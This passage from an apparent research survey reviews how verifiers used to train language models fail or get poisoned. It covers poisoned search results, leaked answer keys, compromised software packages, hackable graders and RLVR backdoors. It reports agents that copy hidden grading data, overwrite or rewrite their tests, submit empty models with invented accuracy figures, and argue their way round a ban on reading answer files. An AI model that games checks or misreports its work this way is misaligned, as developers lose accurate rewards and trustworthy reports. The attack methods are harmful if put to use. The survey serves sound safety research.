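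This is less reassuring for a developer who trains on search results than for somebody who asks a chatbot about a famous event, because an attacker can choose a subject with few reliable pages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may already do so. GRPO could also make obscure subjects more important, because questions that the policy always answers correctly drop out of the training signal. The remaining questions are probably more obscure on average, which would make their search results easier to poison. None of these studies tested a verifier.

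### Answer keys that agents find by searching

Outsiders also change what a search returns without meaning harm. When somebody posts a copy of a test with its answers, an agent taking the test may find it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the records of three Perplexity search agents. They counted each question for which an agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

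The agents found leaked answers on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge), about 1% of those in SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. When the group blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The questions were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the agents had used the leaked answers. The group also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

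Answers can leak through many other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the full text of the pages that agents visited while answering medical questions. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, found both question and answer for nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied. It did so for only about 3% of questions in another test, MedQA, but Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions sampled. The effect on total scores was at most 4%, partly because the agents could answer many of the questions anyway.

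Unlike a false page, a leaked answer key could let the policy copy right answers, which the verifier would be correct to reward. Training would then reinforce looking for answer keys instead of solving problems.

An attacker could also post a copy of the questions with false answers. Han and colleagues describe an agent that worked out its own answer, found a different one in a leaked dataset and used the leaked one. The agent's own answer was wrong in that case, but an agent that trusts answer keys might also defer to a false one. Checking against a stored reference answer would expose the error, but a verifier that searched the web might find the same false key, especially since the page would contain the question's exact wording.

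### Software packages and suppliers

An attacker who can change the software around a verifier doesn't need to plant evidence. On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. LiteLLM is a widely used library that connects programs to AI services. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

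PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. FutureSearch, a company that analysed the download records, counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The malware spread quickly because many systems install the newest version automatically. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did so. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

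A verifier that calls its judge model through such a library receives every verdict through the library's code, so a malicious version could change a 0 to a 1 for answers on a chosen subject, however well the judge resisted false evidence. Training software is also exposed. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that attackers took over the account that publishes PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, and released two malicious versions on 30 April 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, explains that the hidden code ran as soon as a program loaded the package. It too stole credentials.

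The LiteLLM attack also reached Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers and counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and unconfirmed reports suggested that the material might include customers' datasets. Stealing data does not itself change any reward, but an attacker with stolen prompts or rubrics would know which questions to target.

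There is no public report that any of these compromises altered a reward, a test or a training task. The malware was built to steal credentials, and Lapsus$ is known for extortion. But an altered reward would be harder to notice than the malware. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the malicious LiteLLM versions, whereas a verifier that gave false rewards on a single subject could keep running without an error message.

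## Audits of test suites, grading scripts and proof checkers

A grader can also give false rewards when nobody has attacked it. Its tests may check too little, an agent may be able to change its results, or it may check a different task from the intended one. Researchers audit finished graders for these faults by submitting work that should fail and counting how much passes. They trained no model on the rewards, so their audits, like the laboratory attacks on fact-checkers, cover only the step from a flawed source to a wrong verdict.

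### Tests that accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. An agent submits a patch for an issue, and the grader runs the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for tasks on which a wrong patch would pass. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and could try again after reading the failure logs.

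Rajan first reported that wrong patches passed on 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. Later checks showed that on three of those 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were copies of the official fix, so the grader had been right to accept them. The corrected rate is 22.4%, or 11 tasks. Some of the patches that passed on those 11 tasks may also be valid alternatives to the official fix. Counting only patches that a reader labelled as hacks gives a rate of 16.3%, and counting only patches that fail on inputs described in the issue gives 8.2%.

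The rate also depends on the attacker. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got wrong patches accepted on 57.8% of the tasks when it could see up to 30 lines of the official fix and 32.0% when it could not. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

R2E-Gym is a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Rajan's first version reported a rate of 25% on it, or four of 16 usable tasks. The corrected count is two to four, because Rajan had not kept the patches and could not recheck them.

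Rajan also examined patches that had already earned a reward in two public training datasets, SWE-smith's and R2E-Gym's, and judged 6.9% of them wrong in one and 5.4% in the other. These figures are more relevant to training because the agents that wrote the patches were trying to solve the tasks.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in ordinary runs by recent models. Its auditing agent reads the task description, looks for requirements that a passing patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts against the patch only if the official solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the description requires the behaviour. In one task, the official test checked only that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. The submitted program cut off the end of the compressed data, which made it smaller but unreadable.

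Of 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed this audit. The failure rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid such weaknesses. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches on a later version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 0.9% as wrong.

The two audits used different models and patches, but their results probably differ mostly because they counted different things as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the official solution on a stated requirement, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Only 12 patches remained after Rajan required two model judges and a stricter review to agree that the difference mattered. The true rate probably lies between the two. Language models made the final judgment in both audits.

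Both figures are shares of the passing patches, whereas a false positive rate is the share of wrong patches that pass. If every patch that failed the official tests was wrong, Yao and colleagues' counts imply a false positive rate of about 24% on SWE-bench Verified and 27% on DeepSWE. By this measure, the two benchmarks' tests are about equally lenient. SWE-bench Verified looks better in the audit mainly because the agents solved more of its tasks.

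Tests added to strengthen a suite can also be wrong. Rajan had a model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, and of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix. One would make a grader reject correct answers because it required a function in the web framework Django to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the opposite.

Math answer checkers make this second kind of mistake more often. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

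All of these look like honest mistakes, but they are so common that it would be hard to tell a supplier who wrote a weak test on purpose from one who was careless.

### Graders that the agent can alter

Stronger tests don't help if the agent can change the reported result. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, map where the grader handles material from the agent under test, and write an exploit that scores highly without solving any tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

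BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it succeeded on almost all tasks because the grader accepted test results from an environment that the submitted patch could alter. Rajan's original attacker had beaten the tests on 22.4% of tasks in that benchmark.

Wang and colleagues counted 219 flaws and sorted them into eight classes. Some, such as instructions hidden in an answer, are known from attacks on judge models. Others involve reference solutions that the agent can access. The most damaging were running the agent and the grader in the same environment and trusting output that the agent can influence. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, so the total matters less than whether any flaw affects every task.

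In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) focused on flaws in individual tasks. They told three models to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks for agents, taken from five public benchmarks, without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round on the most promising tasks, they confirmed that 331 tasks, about 18%, were hackable. Rates ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the benchmarks.

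Many of the successful attempts did not tamper with the grader. Of 3,632 confirmed hacks, 2,243 included a program that passed the tests but had no real logic, which is a weakness of the tests. In 428, the agent replaced or modified system tools or libraries. Moving the grader to another machine would stop much of this tampering but do little about programs that exploit weak tests.

Some newer graders have resisted attacks better. Rajan attacked 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, released in 2026, and found wrong solutions that passed on only two of them, both after the attacker had read the grader's code.

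### What agents do without instructions to cheat

These attackers were looking for flaws, but a policy being trained to earn a reward may not look for any. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) therefore gave 13 models ordinary work with no mention of cheating: cleaning data and training a small model, tracing faults through logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing damaged records. Each task had an honest solution and possible shortcuts.

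In one log task, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data that the task description had not mentioned and copied the answers from it, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it did not open the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

On standard tasks, the share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions with the same loopholes, the share rose for all 13 models and ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%. Many of the individual increases are too small to be reliable, but the fact that every model's share rose suggests that models cheat more when honest work takes longer.

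The rate also rose sharply when Thaman linked five tasks together. The fifth task in each chain was the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see, so the agent could no longer confirm its own work. Training may also matter. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining with DeepSeek-R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning in later training, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

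Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to records of each agent's commands and file access. In a manual check, 47 of 50 flagged runs were exploits, and none of 50 unflagged runs was. The rules could still miss new tricks. An exploit does not always produce a false positive. The answers o3 copied were correct, while a hidden check caught the figures DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented.

### Loopholes planted to be counted

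Another way to count cheating is to plant a loophole and record every use of it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, wrap an existing task in a program through which all of the agent's actions pass. For each planted loophole, the designer writes a function

h(o, a) = 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise

The hack rate is the share of runs in which any such function returns 1 at any step. Computing it doesn't require interpreting the agent's motives or using a judge model.

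The group applied this to text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi by giving agents a simulated file system that contained a hidden solution or game code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the agent could find its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent read.

Across 12 models and 21 games, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2%. Rates also varied widely by type of loophole, with models exploiting the game bug in 34.8% of runs but altering the opponent's input in only 3.8%. Models generally cheated more as the games became harder, and explicit instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

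In a series of ten Wordle games, agents that remembered earlier games often played several before finding the hidden solution. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The series took place in a single session with no change to the model's weights, but it shows that a shortcut can go from rare to common once an agent finds it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) used the same method on 89 realistic command-line tasks. They put the official solution and the grader's tests in a folder the agent could open, and installed a monitor that logged every access. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed these files, under increasingly detailed instructions.

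| Model | No warning | Warning of a possible vulnerability | Warning of an information leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

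The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating, because a notice in the folder explained what the files were for but did not tell the agent to stay out. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The behavior in the later columns is harder to excuse. In one run under the strictest instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still execute the forbidden files because the rule covered only reading them.

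An agent's motive does not affect its reward. A policy that copies the official solution passes the tests and earns the reward whether or not it knew that copying was forbidden.

The monitor can detect only cheating that touches the planted files, so these rates are lower bounds on the total rate of cheating. But they may overstate how often agents would find a natural flaw, because a folder of answers is easier to find than a subtle weakness in a test.

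### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker leaves much less room for error than a test suite because it checks every step instead of a few examples. The main weakness is that the translation into Lean may not capture the intended problem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five sets of Lean problems. Some of the Lean statements were weaker than the original problems. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version left out the equality cases, so a policy could earn the full reward by proving only the inequality.

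Other statements were vacuous, meaning that their assumptions contradicted each other. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the kernel will accept a proof that doesn't involve the intended mathematics. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence. Under the Lean definition, 0 always counted as a period, so the assumption could not hold.

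Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. A translator who forgets this may produce a statement that looks right to a mathematician but is false or trivial in Lean. A mathlib update that revises a definition can likewise change the meaning of every statement that uses it.

The audit's automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them for defects the software could prove. These counts are poor estimates of how common errors are, because the checks covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks and so counted many problems more than once, and many of the unproven warnings may be harmless. More than half of the proven defects came from ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. Nearly all of the ProverBench defects involved axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If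 a problem file contains its own conclusion as an axiom, a prover can cite it instead of proving it.

Some defects make a problem impossible instead of easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In GRPO, an unprovable statement gives every rollout a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from it. Weakened and vacuous statements do more harm, because the policy is rewarded for proving something other than the intended problem.

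The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in one of Lean's proof-building commands could make a proof look complete when the kernel had not checked it. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. These proofs show that a prover can come across a loophole that its developers had missed. Three proofs are too few, however, to support Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward.

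A system can also exploit a mistranslated problem even when the software works correctly. Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, solved a Lean version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof.

### From an audit to a training run

An audit can show that a grader has a flaw, but a policy can learn to exploit the flaw only if some of its rollouts already do. Rajan's attacker was told to find flaws and could sometimes see part of the official fix, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often a policy would stumble on them. Tests that don't instruct the model to cheat give a closer estimate, but their results vary widely with the loophole. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on two other cheating benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests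 contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, including those that come from exploits. An exploit that is the only success among eight rollouts has an advantage of +2.65, but only +0.38 if six others solve the task honestly. GRPO therefore reinforces exploiting the same flaw most strongly on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve, which are also the tasks on which agents seem most inclined to cheat.

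The damage also depends on how widely the trick works. In an audit of SWE-bench Pro V2, another set of programming tasks, Rajan found a passing patch that was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. A policy that learned this table would gain nothing on other tasks, although it might learn to write tables for tests in general. BenchJack found flaws that worked on nearly every task in a benchmark, and a policy that learned to exploit such a flaw would earn a reward on nearly all of those tasks.

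A grader's error rate can also change as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge model that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. An audit before training would miss a similar decline during training. However, the measurement compared different models and did not follow a single policy through training.

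A clean result also doesn't prove that a grader is sound. Rajan had an agent attack the graders for a set of scientific tasks, and the agent failed on all 61 that it finished. When Rajan instead corrupted the official outputs in known ways and ran them through 40 of the graders, five accepted clearly wrong results. One gave full reward to a table in which every required location was "not a number".

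Rajan tried to connect audit results to the behaviour of real models. The first version of the study compared 134 sets of results on SWE-bench Verified and found that models passed hackable tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, which seemed to show that they benefited from the weak tests. In the revised version, Rajan reports that labelling tasks as hackable at random could produce a similar gap. A stronger attacker's labels gave a larger gap, but it too reflected how easy the tasks were to pass.

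## Training runs with a flawed or poisoned verifier

Whether a policy will exploit a flaw depends on what it tries during training, so the most direct test is to train one on the flawed reward. Most of the researchers discussed here chose tasks that can be checked exactly with little compute, then trained the policy on a flawed reward instead of the exact check. They used an oracle reward, a more trusted score kept out of training, to see whether the policy was really improving.

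### One rewarded word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps and added one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model got right in a single attempt after training. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

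| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

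Random errors mostly did little harm, although rejecting half of OLMo's correct answers left it 13.5 points behind after the same number of steps. Rejecting answers in a common format did even less harm, because the models stopped using it. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, while OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

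Rewarding wrong answers was worse, and the damage depended on what the policy had to do to earn the reward. When the word "Certainly" earned it, the policy started its answer with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. It stopped improving because almost every attempt scored 1, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. When "python" earned the reward, the policy began to write Python-like code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced this habit.

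The verifier's initial error rate did not predict collapse, since a verifier that at first accepted very few wrong answers could still cause a complete collapse. The effect of accepting near misses was just as hard to predict. When Egashira and colleagues kept only the half of the accepted range above or below the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse. A one-sided range probably trains the model to overestimate or underestimate.

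To explain which triggers do the most damage, they calculated each trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain trigger t, and A\*(y) is the advantage that output y would have with a perfect verifier. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong answers have −0.58. A phrase that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about +0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58, so rewarding it moves the policy away from right answers.

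They then trained OLMo about 60 times, rewarding a different three-word phrase each time. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and the model's true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The model stopped using that phrase, and its true reward reached 0.89. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau.

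The effect also depends on how often the trigger earns the reward. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. A likely reason is that a right answer always earned the reward, so once a model could solve the sum more than half the time, solving it earned more reward on average than using the word.

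The harm a verifier flaw does can depend on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect on it. But a verifier that accepted near misses made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, while it only held back the other two models.

Egashira and colleagues planted these flaws themselves, but policies have found similar ones in ordinary judge models. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third, researchers gave judges eight biases, and the policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never found the other two.

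### When the policy can rewrite its tests

A policy with write access to its tests can use the same trick on every task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can write a correct expression, change the target in the problem file, or edit the test so that it always returns "true". The training reward depends on the test result, while the oracle reward checks the expression against the original problem.

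Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with GRPO. The other six got better at the game instead, so policies did not always find an available loophole.

Khalifa and colleagues then took six of the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions were hacks. That small share was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheat in later training, in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peaks, and their true reward fell. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

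The fine-tuning data also seems to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers also tested three smaller models, keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three models began cheating later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating in about 19% of rollouts with 5% hacks and in about half with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at all three percentages. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports rapid exploitation in the same game when 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks.

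These hacks got into the data by accident, but the result suggests that a data supplier could plant them deliberately. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the cheating that the demonstrations had taught, so the supplier would not need to change the verifier or any source it reads.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let models rewrite the tests for LeetCode programming problems of medium and high difficulty. They did not tell the models to do so. Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B went through the same three stages in all five repetitions:

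1. For about 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the new tests were ones that the model's own code failed.
2. The models then turned to solving the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang took away write access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without it. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

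The models' return to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, but Llama did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models started cheating again.

They call their set-up a stress test and do not consider this kind of access typical of production systems.

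### Exact scores beside flawed ones

Open-ended tasks rarely have an oracle reward that is both exact and easy to compute. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, the task of explaining access-control decisions. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model being trained must name the features that determined the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features mattered and score the explanation.

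The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each of several flawed verifiers and evaluated it on new rule sets using the exact score. Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The model's true score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

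| Verifier | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Rewards naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
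| Checks whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Neither of the last two verifiers penalizes naming too many features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one explanation, it named eight features when only three mattered. With the last verifier, the flawed score reached 0.940 in the first run while the true score fell to 0.667, so a developer who saw only the training reward would have thought the run was going well.

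Checking only the decision caused a different failure. Nearly every rollout reached the correct decision, so the rewards within a group were usually identical, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

Random errors did more damage here than in the arithmetic experiments. Each explanation has ten features that can be misread, so a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of rollouts. The run was also short, which left little time to make up for slower learning.

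The missing-rule test comes closest to an out-of-date source. Removing a rule changes between 2.3% and 10.1% of all decisions, depending on the rule, yet the final scores were about as good as with the exact verifier. A language model judge was also harmless, with a final score of 0.865. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that these verifiers gave wrong scores but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends mostly on the ranking.

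This is reassuring about old sources in general but less so about a targeted falsehood, because the evaluation used new rule sets. It measured the policy's general skill at explaining decisions, not whether the policy had learned wrong explanations for the decisions that the missing rule should have controlled.

The direction of the effect on true score is much better established than its size. In the original runs, training with the last verifier in the table left the true score about 0.22 points lower than training with the exact one did. In ten repetitions with different software, models and settings, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, and in seven of them it exceeded twice its standard error.

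### Weak tests that did little harm

The audits described earlier found many ordinary software tests that also reward wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such tests. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward for one set and the extra tests for the other, and kept everything else the same. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained five times for 400 steps with each reward. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including how large a loss would count as important, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

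Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests, but the two groups of models did almost equally well on 292 problems kept out of training. The models trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points on those problems, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the threshold for an important loss.

Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang judged 47.6% to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as errors in the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. On one problem, the tests used for reward repeatedly accepted wrong programs, but all 55 of these programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single exploit.

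The models also seemed to make these mistakes before training. Zhang looked at 11 persistent kinds of wrong output, and nine were at least as common among accepted wrong programs from untrained models. Training on the weak tests appears to have left existing mistakes in place without teaching the policy to look for loopholes.

Two other small models gave similar results in training. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and still found no growth in the false positives, although one of these tests could have missed a moderate increase. The result may not hold for larger models or much longer training.

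Two things could explain why these tests did so little harm. A wrong program that passed one problem's tests was useless on the others, so the policy had no general shortcut to learn. The tests also accepted correct programs, so these earned the same reward as incorrect ones that passed in the same group. A poisoned page could remove this second protection by making the verifier reject the true answer.

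Some damage could also be invisible in the average. On 47 held-out problems with weak original tests, the models trained on those tests were 1.60 points behind. But this comparison was exploratory, and the difference was reversed for one of the other models.

### Wrong reference answers

A corrupted web page can also supply a wrong reference answer, which affects every rollout on that question. The closest published training experiments changed the answers or rewards directly. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

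In another experiment they cite, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An attacker might introduce similarly plausible errors by planting a common misconception. However, the benchmarks contained different questions, so the figures don't show how often the model learned the specific wrong answers it was rewarded for.

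Reversing a rubric's criteria, so that it rewarded the opposite of what it should, had a much larger effect. Gupta and Joshi cite a drop in score from 23.4 to 2.9. Omitting criteria did much less harm. Both results fit the earlier theory, in which learning changes direction only when J falls below 0.

Accidental errors in reference answers may also make training unstable. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, examined the public training records of Search-R1, a model that learned to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Its reward collapsed after about 160 steps. The SearchGym researchers had a language model check Search-R1's training questions, and it found problems with 20.6% of them:

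- 12.8% had answers that change over time, such as India's rank among the world's economies.
- 4.7% were unclear.
- 2.8% had factually wrong answers. One reference answer gave the monkey in *The Lion King* the name Kwaheri instead of Rafiki.
- 0.4% mixed languages.

SearchGym blames the collapse on these flaws, which could penalize correct reasoning and reward guesses that happened to match a wrong answer. The paper introduces an artificial alternative with about 3,600 documents on a fictional world and more than 41,000 questions that a policy could answer from them. Training on these questions was stable, and the models did better than Search-R1 on standard question-answering tests.

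This comparison does not establish the cause, because the group took Search-R1's curve from its public records and did not repeat the run with the bad questions removed. Their own model also had a different set of tools, and its training was planned to move from easy to hard questions. Four versions of Search-R1 based on Qwen2.5-7B had average scores between 39.7 and 52.6, depending on the starting model and the training algorithm, so data quality was not the only influence.

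There is also reason to doubt that answers that change over time caused most of the harm. The questions and answers were collected before 2019, and the policy searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an answer that is out of date today might have matched the pages the policy was reading. In any case, Search-R1's verifier compared answers with a stored reference and did not search for evidence. A mismatch between that reference and the pages could corrupt the reward, but no document misled the verifier during training.

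### Attacks through prompts and simulators

Outsiders can also corrupt other parts of the training system. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the training questions and left the verifier and its reference answers alone. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

One attack added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 questions on mathematics, science or programming. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request and was designed so that the policy would answer the problem only if it complied with the request. If the policy refused, it stopped without an answer and received no reward. GRPO therefore reinforced the harmful responses, even though the verifier judged every answer correctly.

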